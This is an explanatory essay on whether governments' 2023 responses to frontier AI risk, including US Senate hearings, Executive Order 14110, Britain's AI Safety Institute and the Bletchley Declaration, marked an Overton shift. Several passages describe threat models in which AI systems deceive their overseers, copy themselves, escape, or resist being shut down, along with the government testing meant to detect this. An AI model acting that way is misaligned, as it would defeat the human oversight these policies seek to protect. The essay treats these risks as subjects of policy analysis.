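# Did governments' response to AI risk in 2023 show an Overton shift?

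## What is an Overton shift, and where did governments stand before 2023?

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without being thought extreme. An Overton shift is a change in that range that makes a once-extreme policy acceptable, or the reverse. In 2023, many people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) came to believe that such a shift was happening. That year, the US Senate held a hearing on the dangers of advanced AI, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The attention to frontier risk was new. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models of the day ("frontier AI", in the British government's phrase), whether because people misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon, or because people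 lose control of them. Its most extreme form is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Observers disagreed at the time about what these events meant. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after Biden's order, took them as clear signs that society would give AI "something approaching both the attention and diligence it deserves". It argued against the assumption, common in stories of AI catastrophe, that humanity would ignore the danger until too late. The author expected substantial regulation whether or not activists pushed for it, and estimated a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. The author conceded that legislators might well write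 bad rules.

A September commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, acknowledged that talk of superintelligence had reached congressional hearings and the UN Security Council and had begun to shape policy. It criticized this influence, calling claims that superintelligence was close "speculative and technically disputed" and warning that acting on them could divert resources from more ordinary problems.

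So the two sides agreed that the talk had changed. It is a separate and harder question whether a previously unacceptable policy became acceptable.

### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to prospective donors why they should fund a think tank when politicians pass the laws. According to the Mackinac Center, his answer was that politicians can pass only a narrow range of policies, which he called "the window of political possibilities".

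In the model, the possible policies on a subject lie along a spectrum. For schooling, the spectrum runs from no government involvement to federal control of every school. Virtually no American politician supports either extreme. The policies politicians do support, such as tax-funded school districts and regulated private schools, lie in between. The window can move along the spectrum, widen, or narrow. For example, the United States once banned alcohol by federal law, but almost no politician today would endorse doing so again.

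The items on the spectrum are policies rather than topics. Abolishing public schools is outside the window, for example, but education as a topic has no place on the spectrum. Popular usage is looser. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* defines the term as the acceptable range of "public discourse". By that definition, a senator who asks about human extinction without embarrassment is evidence of a shift, but by Overton's, the senator would also have to be able to support a policy to address it.

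In this theory, the window moves mainly because society's values and norms change, and politicians are "more followers than they are leaders", in the Mackinac Center's words. A politician can move the window by endorsing a policy outside it, but this is rare. Joseph Lehman, the center's president, told a local chamber of commerce that people credit politicians with changing the law when their part is "only the end result", according to the center's account of the talk. If this is right, government action is late evidence of a shift, because opinion has usually moved before officials act.

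It would be circular to treat a government's adoption of a policy as the only sign that the policy is acceptable, because every new policy would then prove a shift. Some new policies were acceptable all along but had not come up. To tell these apart from real shifts, we need to know what governments were willing to consider beforehand and what happened to the policy afterwards.

### Four tests

The events of 2023 can therefore face four tests, each harder to pass than the one before.

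- **Attention:** officials discuss the risk. A senator asks a witness whether AI could cause human extinction.
- **Endorsement:** officials assert the risk in their own voice. A prime minister warns in a speech that people could lose control of AI.
- **Adoption:** officials act on the risk. A law obliges developers to check, before release, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.
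- **Persistence:** the change outlasts the government that made it. The other party wins an election and keeps the law.

A shift in Overton's sense requires adoption, because attention and endorsement are only talk. It also requires persistence, because a single government may act ahead of its voters without lasting effect.

The evidence would count against a shift if governments talked at length but adopted nothing, if they adopted only measures they already found acceptable before 2023, or if their successors scrapped the measures without political consequences.

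### What governments had said by March 2023

The earliest of the main documents is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, issued the report in the last months of the Obama administration, after five public workshops (one of them on safety and control) and 161 written responses from the public. The report fairly described the worry about superintelligence, which was that machines might design ever better machines until humans lost control of their destiny and were perhaps "extinct at worst".

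The council then advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", partly because the experts it relied on thought that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, was decades away. It also argued that government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.

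This was a polite dismissal, accompanied by some research. Even so, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make superhuman AI safe, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), which suggests that people in the field then expected little of governments. Respectable opinion varied widely in the public responses that MIRI excerpted. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed research that included how to stop an AI system from resisting human interference. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. In an interview with *Wired*, President Obama saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence, but he expected future generations to handle it and had told his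 national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

British politicians took much the same line for several years, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". In 2019 Boris Johnson, as prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy followed at the time.

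The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 stated, near the end of its chapter on governance, that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Non-aligned means that the system's goals do not match those of the people it is supposed to serve. The government promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, and that officials would work with the security services, defence and leading researchers to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither promise placed any duty on a company, and neither had a target date, unlike the white paper on regulation promised in the same list.

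Britain had already passed the tests of attention and endorsement two years before Bletchley. This passage makes it hard to maintain that the idea was wholly foreign to government before 2023. But its importance is easy to overstate, because it is short and Ritchie and colleagues judge that regulation stayed focused on matters such as bias, transparency and jobs. In a follow-up policy paper in July 2022, the government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

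Frontier risk, meanwhile, was no longer getting attention in Washington. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House issued in October 2022, is about automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, health care and lending. The accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), describes harms such as bias, discrimination and unequal opportunity, but not extinction or loss of control. JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* notes that the Blueprint was nonbinding and did not constitute US government policy. It did, however, recommend that developers test automated systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards, so testing before release was a respectable proposal in Washington before anyone there linked it to frontier risk.

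In March 2023 the UK Government published a white paper on AI regulation that named "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. It proposed a new central function to monitor such risks. The response from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quoted a researcher who found this "encouraging".

UK ministers wrote that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include the one behind ChatGPT, because rules might stifle innovation. In the same passage, they suggested that government could track the computing power developers used in training, perhaps with "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". The government asked the public whether measuring computing power was a good idea, but did not propose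 to require anything.

These positions set a fairly high bar for showing an Overton shift in the rest of 2023. Research, monitoring and official study of catastrophic risk were each already acceptable to at least one of the two governments, and the UK government was open to discussing compulsory reporting. A government that did only these things would have been carrying out old intentions, perhaps with more money and urgency. None of the four documents proposed a binding duty on the developers of the most powerful models because of frontier risk.

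### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Ritchie and colleagues call this a watershed because many members of the public were using an advanced AI model directly for the first time.

Within months, some people were claiming that the window was widening. *The Overton Window widens* (Akash, 2023), a post that had comments by 23 March, tried to reassure people who worried that they would look strange if they talked about AI overpowering humanity. Its evidence, collected in about an hour, included articles in *The New York Times*, *Time* and other outlets, warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking (Hawking's from 2014), and statements by the heads of AI companies, one of whom had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

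Nearly all of this concerns what people could say in public. A commenter on *The Overton Window widens* looked for examples among politicians but was "not really aware of US policymakers who have discussed existential risks from AI". The nearest examples were Representative Ted Lieu, who wanted a dedicated agency to regulate AI, and Senator Chris Murphy, who had tweeted that "something is coming" and that the country was not ready.

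The post contained one piece of evidence about policy, a poll in which 55% of Americans favored a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. On Overton's theory, the poll deserves more weight than the press cuttings, because if politicians follow the public, a shift should appear first in public opinion. But it is easy to agree with a pollster, and the poll does not show that anyone would base their vote on the issue.

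The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute also called for new regulatory authorities, certification and liability rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British investor Ian Hogarth. Unlike most of the warnings Akash had collected, the letter proposed a specific and drastic policy.

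According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), it also drew strong objections from many AI policy specialists, and the dispute exposed a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about the harms AI was already doing and people worried about more powerful future systems. A survey that forum users circulated on 5 April found 69% of Americans in favor of a six-month pause, though few respondents could have known about the idea for more than a couple of weeks.

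The online discussion *Widening Overton Window* reviewed the days after the letter. *Time* had published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Several members of Congress had spoken about the risks of AI, and a Fox News reporter had asked at a White House press conference what the president was doing about existential risk from AI. But one participant thought the chance for real conversation might not last, and another feared that Congress would pass a useless law and everyone would forget the matter once the shock of GPT wore off.

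On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three executives met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month. The statement named no policy, which probably made it easier to sign than the pause letter. A day later, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) contrasted the statement with the British government's position on regulation, which was still "keenly light touch".

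## How far did Washington go in 2023?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first of six hearings on AI oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript, *Transcript*, the same day.

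Altman asked for regulation. He suggested requiring developers to get a license and pass safety tests for any model above a certain threshold of capability, though he later retreated from this position. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the threshold. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the computing power used in training, but that he would prefer a list of dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

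The senators were slower to take up the reason for such a license. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, read out Altman's line that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, since unemployment was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied that GPT-4 was a tool, that it would automate some jobs away, and that better ones would appear. Montgomery talked about retraining. Marcus, speaking last, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but did not say how. Blumenthal thanked him and handed the questioning to Josh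 Hawley, the senior Republican.

A senator read a warning about human extinction into the record and took it to be about unemployment. The warning's author did not correct the misreading until another witness objected.

Senator John Kennedy raised the subject again when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to propose rules. Altman's proposals included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Altman (2023) also disclosed in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had done a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could act autonomously. But near the end Marcus said the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks", and Altman thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks.

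In May, senators of both parties could openly favor licensing, though mostly for reasons unrelated to loss of control. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared it to the licensing of nuclear power plants, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, had concluded that Congress needed a new agency. Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies and preferred to let injured people sue. No one backed the six-month pause. Blumenthal compared it to "sticking our head in the sand", Cory Booker said "nobody's pausing", and even Marcus, who had signed the letter, did not think a pause was realistic.

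### The July hearing

Ten weeks later, Blumenthal opened the second hearing by describing an AI system "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and told the witnesses that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of dangers that might include human extinction. He wanted a new agency to license high-risk development and to research countermeasures, for example against a system that resisted being turned off. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that he returned to the theme throughout the afternoon.

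The choice of witnesses helps to explain the change. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the founders of deep learning, had come to believe that human-level AI could arrive within a few years or decades. He told the senators that the right regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of about 100, but not to zero. Stuart Russell of Berkeley cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control, and asked for a compulsory kill switch for systems that replicate themselves or break into other computers. He was blunter in his written testimony, warning that artificial general intelligence could bring catastrophe "up to and including human extinction", given how little anyone knew about controlling it (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

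Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, focused on misuse. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Current models could supply some of the steps missing from textbooks and search engines, though unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years, and wanted new models to pass safety tests before release.

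This hearing easily passes the test of attention, but endorsement is less clear because it came mainly from one man. Only five senators attended. Amy Klobuchar asked mostly about election fakes and scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and songwriters. Hawley thought the "true nightmare" was a world in which a few corporations controlled AI. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) lists his questions about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, praised the committee's "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Both accounts are fair, since the hearing ran for more than two hours and covered all these subjects.

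In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a license from an independent body. This is the best evidence of an Overton shift from the Senate in 2023, because two senators from opposite parties proposed binding restrictions on frontier developers and neither was ostracized for it. But Congress did not enact the framework.

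### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

Separately, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, where more than 150 experts briefed senators. Hawley skipped the first, objecting that it let the heads of the largest technology companies advise Congress in private.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". A Senate leader would probably not have used that title in 2016, when the White House advised that such concerns should have little effect on policy. Schumer invited people who disagreed about whether there was a problem. They included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, but also Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Janet Haven of the research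 institute Data & Society.

Bourgon argued in a written statement that systems smarter than people would probably be disastrous by default, and asked for domestic regulation, an international coalition and controls on computing hardware. The skeptics objected for different reasons. Ng found the extinction scenarios too vague to evaluate and thought governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Casado worried that rules written for hypothetical dangers would burden open-source developers and protect large incumbents. Haven wanted senators to deal with the harms AI systems were already causing.

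Schumer closed by saying that alignment research was key to reducing existential risk. This was an endorsement from a more powerful senator than Blumenthal. As policy, it was less of a departure, because the US government had already favored research on long-term AI safety in 2016.

The test of what the forums achieved is the roadmap that Schumer's group published in May 2024. It lists the eighth forum under a milder name, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", and records that the participants differed widely in how much they worried about catastrophe but mostly agreed on the need for more research. Its proposals on the subject are cautious:

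- Companies should test their models thoroughly and not release those that fall short of industry standards.
- Senate committees should work out when the law ought to require evaluation before a model's release.
- Committees should consider a system of rules, based on what models can do, that covers short-, medium- and long-term risks.
- Committees should define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

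In each item, the senators leave a question to someone else. The roadmap is much more specific about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. The senators took that figure from a 2021 commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Some of the money would have gone to safety, including a new federal institute for testing models, but the senators left open whether developers should have any legal duty to test for catastrophic risk. On frontier risk, the forums produced attention and some endorsement, but no adoption.

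### Executive Order 14110

The executive branch went further. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some of them compulsory.

The order introduced a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

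1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
3. permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching these abilities.

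The third and most striking example is a presidential order that treated machines that deceive their overseers as a reason to regulate, as researchers such as Russell had been urging for years. But the order does not use the word "extinction" and presents loss of control as one security risk among several.

Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any such model they were developing or intended to develop. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests the company had done on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

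Since nobody could yet measure these dangers reliably, the order set a temporary threshold. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Altman had told Ossoff that this kind of threshold would be the easiest to set.

We can see what this caught with a standard approximation: training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Russell had told the Senate that the model behind ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters and had trained on several hundred billion words. If we take 300 billion tokens, the calculation is

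6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations,

or about one three-hundredth of the threshold. OpenAI did not publish the figures for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI put its training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. No publicly known general-purpose model of 2023 reached it. A company with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best then on sale, running at 40% of their peak speed, would have needed more than nine months of continuous training to get there.

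The duty was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. It still had substance, because companies had to report their plans as well as finished systems, and in January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. But it only required companies to inform the government. A company whose model failed every test could report the failure and release the model anyway, because it did not need the kind of license that Altman, Graham and Blumenthal had discussed.

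Most of the order was about other matters. Eight sections direct agencies to act, and only one of them concerns safety and security. The others deal with innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers and patients, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. They cover discrimination in housing and criminal justice, AI used to monitor employees, fraud against consumers, and visas for foreign experts. A good deal of even the safety section is about labeling AI-generated content and protecting infrastructure. Much of this continued the agenda of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

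Still, the order narrowly passes the test of adoption. In March, compulsory reporting was only an idea that the British government had floated. By the end of October, the United States had imposed it and cited loss of control as one of the reasons. That justification was new, although the policy itself was modest and already partly accepted.

### Did companies and donors produce the change?

Some critics attribute the companies' warnings and calls for licensing to self-interest. Licensing could shut out smaller competitors, and talk of superhuman machines makes a company's product sound powerful. Marcus raised the first worry at the May hearing, warning of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". If Washington took its arguments from the companies, its new concern may have been only the result of lobbying.

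The most detailed study of the hearings is by Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach examined all six hearings in the series, which ran into 2024 and produced 15 hours of testimony, sorted the witnesses by affiliation, and coded passages of one to six lines to find the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. Three stood out:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
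- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must lead it, because they carry American values.

On Leach's account, industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators repeated them with the caveats removed.

The paper describes the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry, but its appendix does not quite support this. The text counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen" participants, while the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them (38%) are labelled only as tech industry. Adding three with mixed labels, including Marcus and Bengio, makes 11 (52%), and adding two with past industry ties makes 13 (62%). Industry was certainly the largest group, but whether it was a majority depends on how one classifies people with mixed backgrounds, such as professors who have also founded companies.

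The evidence that senators learned their assumptions from industry is also thin. For example, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then quotes Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker said it in May, and the executive did not testify until September. Both may have been repeating a common phrase.

More importantly, none of the three assumptions is that AI might escape human control. Leach complains that these assumptions protected the industry from stronger rules. The May and July hearings support this in one respect, since senators dismissed a pause as impossible with hardly any argument. If Leach is right, industry influence better explains why Washington stopped at reporting requirements than why it began to worry about frontier risk.

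The evidence about donors is more direct. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress toward remote dangers and toward licensing rules that would favor companies with ties to the foundation, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In December Politico added that RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the reporting requirements in the executive order.

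The usual reply is that people with nothing to sell gave the same warnings. Russell is the clearest example. He had worked on the problem of control for a decade, Leach's table labels him only as academia, and he asked for recalls that could put an AI company out of business. Bengio wanted research on countermeasures kept out of the hands of for-profit companies. It is hard to see either man as promoting OpenAI's interests. This reply answers the charge of commercial self-interest well, but it is weaker against the charge about donors, because Open Philanthropy had also helped to pay for Russell's research center at Berkeley. Still, a grant does not make an argument wrong, and Turing gave his warning before any of the foundations existed.

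Even if the critics are right about the donors, there could still have been an Overton shift. Overton devised his model for donors, and a foundation that pays for advisers and research is using the method he described. But he expected ideas to win over the public before politicians acted, whereas the advisers in Politico's story tried to influence officials directly, and an executive order needs no vote in Congress. The donors' funding is therefore a reason to doubt how much public support lay behind the order, although polls that spring found that most Americans favored regulation.

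## What did Britain do, and what did 28 countries sign at Bletchley Park?

In the eight months after its March 2023 white paper, the British government changed its tone, spending and diplomacy, but still declined to regulate.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the official readout, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Some of the press took this as an admission, including Silicon UK under the headline *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI*. They read a lot into the readout, which was a joint statement with three companies and only listed existential threats among the topics discussed. The white paper had also already used the word "existential", and the readout defends that paper's approach as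 deliberately "agile".

The prime minister's personal involvement was new. Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives discussed the severity of existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. The House of Lords committee that found AI's real risks "far more mundane" in 2018 had already proposed a global summit in London, though on AI ethics.

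Sunak responded to the extinction statement of 30 May in two stages. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), he said that the "very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers, including "the most extreme risks of all", which he did not specify. He said that Britain would host a summit on AI safety and that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. He also wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, although his government had no plans to regulate frontier AI at home. Much of the speech was a pitch to investors about taxes, visas and start-ups.

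### The speech of 26 October

In the second stage, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he warned that, in the most extreme and least likely cases, "humanity could lose control of AI completely". But he also said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. On policy, he said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

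These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Sunak argued that loss of control was unlikely but would be extremely serious, and that leaders had a duty to act when the developers themselves were warning of it. But he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand, so the government would start by learning to test the models itself.

The speech passes the test of endorsement because Sunak asserted the risk of losing control in his own voice. He was more careful about extinction and mentioned it only by quoting experts, although LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported the line as his own view. To support a binding rule, he would also have had to believe that a particular rule would work and was worth its cost to industry, and he said neither. The speech left Britain's position on Overton's spectrum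 of policies about where it had been in March.

The weak point in Sunak's case was his remark that companies should not be "marking their own homework", because without a law, the government examiner he proposed would see only what the companies chose to share. Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology minister, who after the summit called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about risks that "could end our way of life" and then refused to hurry. Kyle wanted binding requirements for the companies that build the most powerful models. So by November the main opposition party was openly asking for a policy that the government had declined to adopt, which is better evidence of an Overton shift than anything in Sunak's speech.

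### From taskforce to institute

In the spring, Sunak's government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modeled on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Its original purpose was mostly economic. Ritchie and colleagues quote its aim of securing "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" to make Britain a technology superpower by 2030.

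In June the government turned the taskforce toward safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed the pause letter in March and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race" to build artificial general intelligence. Britain did not adopt a pause, but the government was evidently willing to appoint someone who had publicly asked for one.

The government then renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November converted it into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* says the body's purpose has "always been the same" under all these names, which overlooks its beginnings as an industrial policy. The institute kept the safety research and testing. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the work of finding public-sector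 uses for AI and building up British capabilities stayed in the technology department.

The institute's founding document, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on safety, and to share information with governments, companies and the public. Its first evaluations were to cover four subjects:

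- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it much easier to commit cybercrime or to obtain chemical or biological weapons.
- **Effects on society:** bias, manipulation, invasion of privacy and damage to democratic institutions.
- **Security:** how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone tries to break them.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

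In the foreword, technology secretary Michelle Donelan quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Seven years earlier, a think-tank analyst had advised the White House to leave doomsday scenarios to science fiction.

The institute had no power over companies. According to the same document, it "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its channels for sharing information were voluntary. A company could refuse to take part, or it could receive an alarming result and release the model anyway. By contrast, the American reporting rule, which President Biden had signed three days before the institute opened, required companies to disclose their test results.

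Voluntary access produced some testing. About eight months after the taskforce began work, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had started examining advanced models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said he would once have expected such a government body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found it worked as fast as a start-up.

This meets the standard of adoption, but only modestly. The institute was partly a well-funded way of keeping the 2021 strategy's promise to study catastrophic risks. It went further than the monitoring ministers had proposed in March by having civil servants test a private company's unreleased model for its ability to deceive people. But the testing put little burden on the companies, and several of their chief executives praised the institute in the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Their approval suggests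 that the policy was never far outside the Overton window.

### What the declaration commits its signatories to

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

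The declaration's central passage concerns AI models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They called it "especially urgent" to understand these dangers better.

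The signatories endorsed this concern, though in diplomatic language. "Issues of control" is milder than Sunak's reference to loss of control, and the words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" do not appear. The British government had been blunter on its own in its 2021 strategy. The change at Bletchley was that 27 other countries endorsed a similar idea.

China's signature was the hardest to get and probably the most significant. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, and it was unclear whether China would accept. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said that those who opposed the invitation and those who thought China would never agree had both been wrong. China's signature is hard to attribute to the American donors and companies whose influence worried critics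 in Washington, although those donors and companies may well have influenced the British hosts who drafted the text.

The declaration is much weaker on what anyone should do. Its signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They then "encourage" developers to be open, as the context allows, about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments themselves resolved to:

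- build a shared scientific understanding of the risks;
- develop "risk-based policies", which could differ from country to country;
- support an international network of research on frontier safety;
- meet again in 2024.

They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which was close to the British government's slogan. The declaration contains no license, computing power threshold, reporting duty, deadline or penalty, and every signatory could comply without changing anything. It does not mention military uses of AI.

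The declaration also covers other subjects at length. Before discussing frontier AI, the signatories list fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights, and call all of these "critically important". A government that cared only about those issues could have signed sincerely. This breadth helps explain why so many countries agreed, and it means that a signature is not necessarily evidence of deep concern about losing control of AI.

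### The testing statement and the scientific report

Accounts of Bletchley often treat a second agreement as part of the declaration. On 2 November a smaller group issued a statement on testing, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the European Union. China was not included, and Sunak described the group's governments as "like-minded". Ten companies also joined, counting Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately. The others were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

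Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) likewise records agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models". The statement itself is more cautious. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models. They "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in the ability to evaluate them, but nobody specified what would happen if a model failed.

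The third product was a scientific report. Every country at the summit, including China, backed a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing. Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report was to summarize existing research and make no policy recommendations, so governments could support it without committing to any rule.

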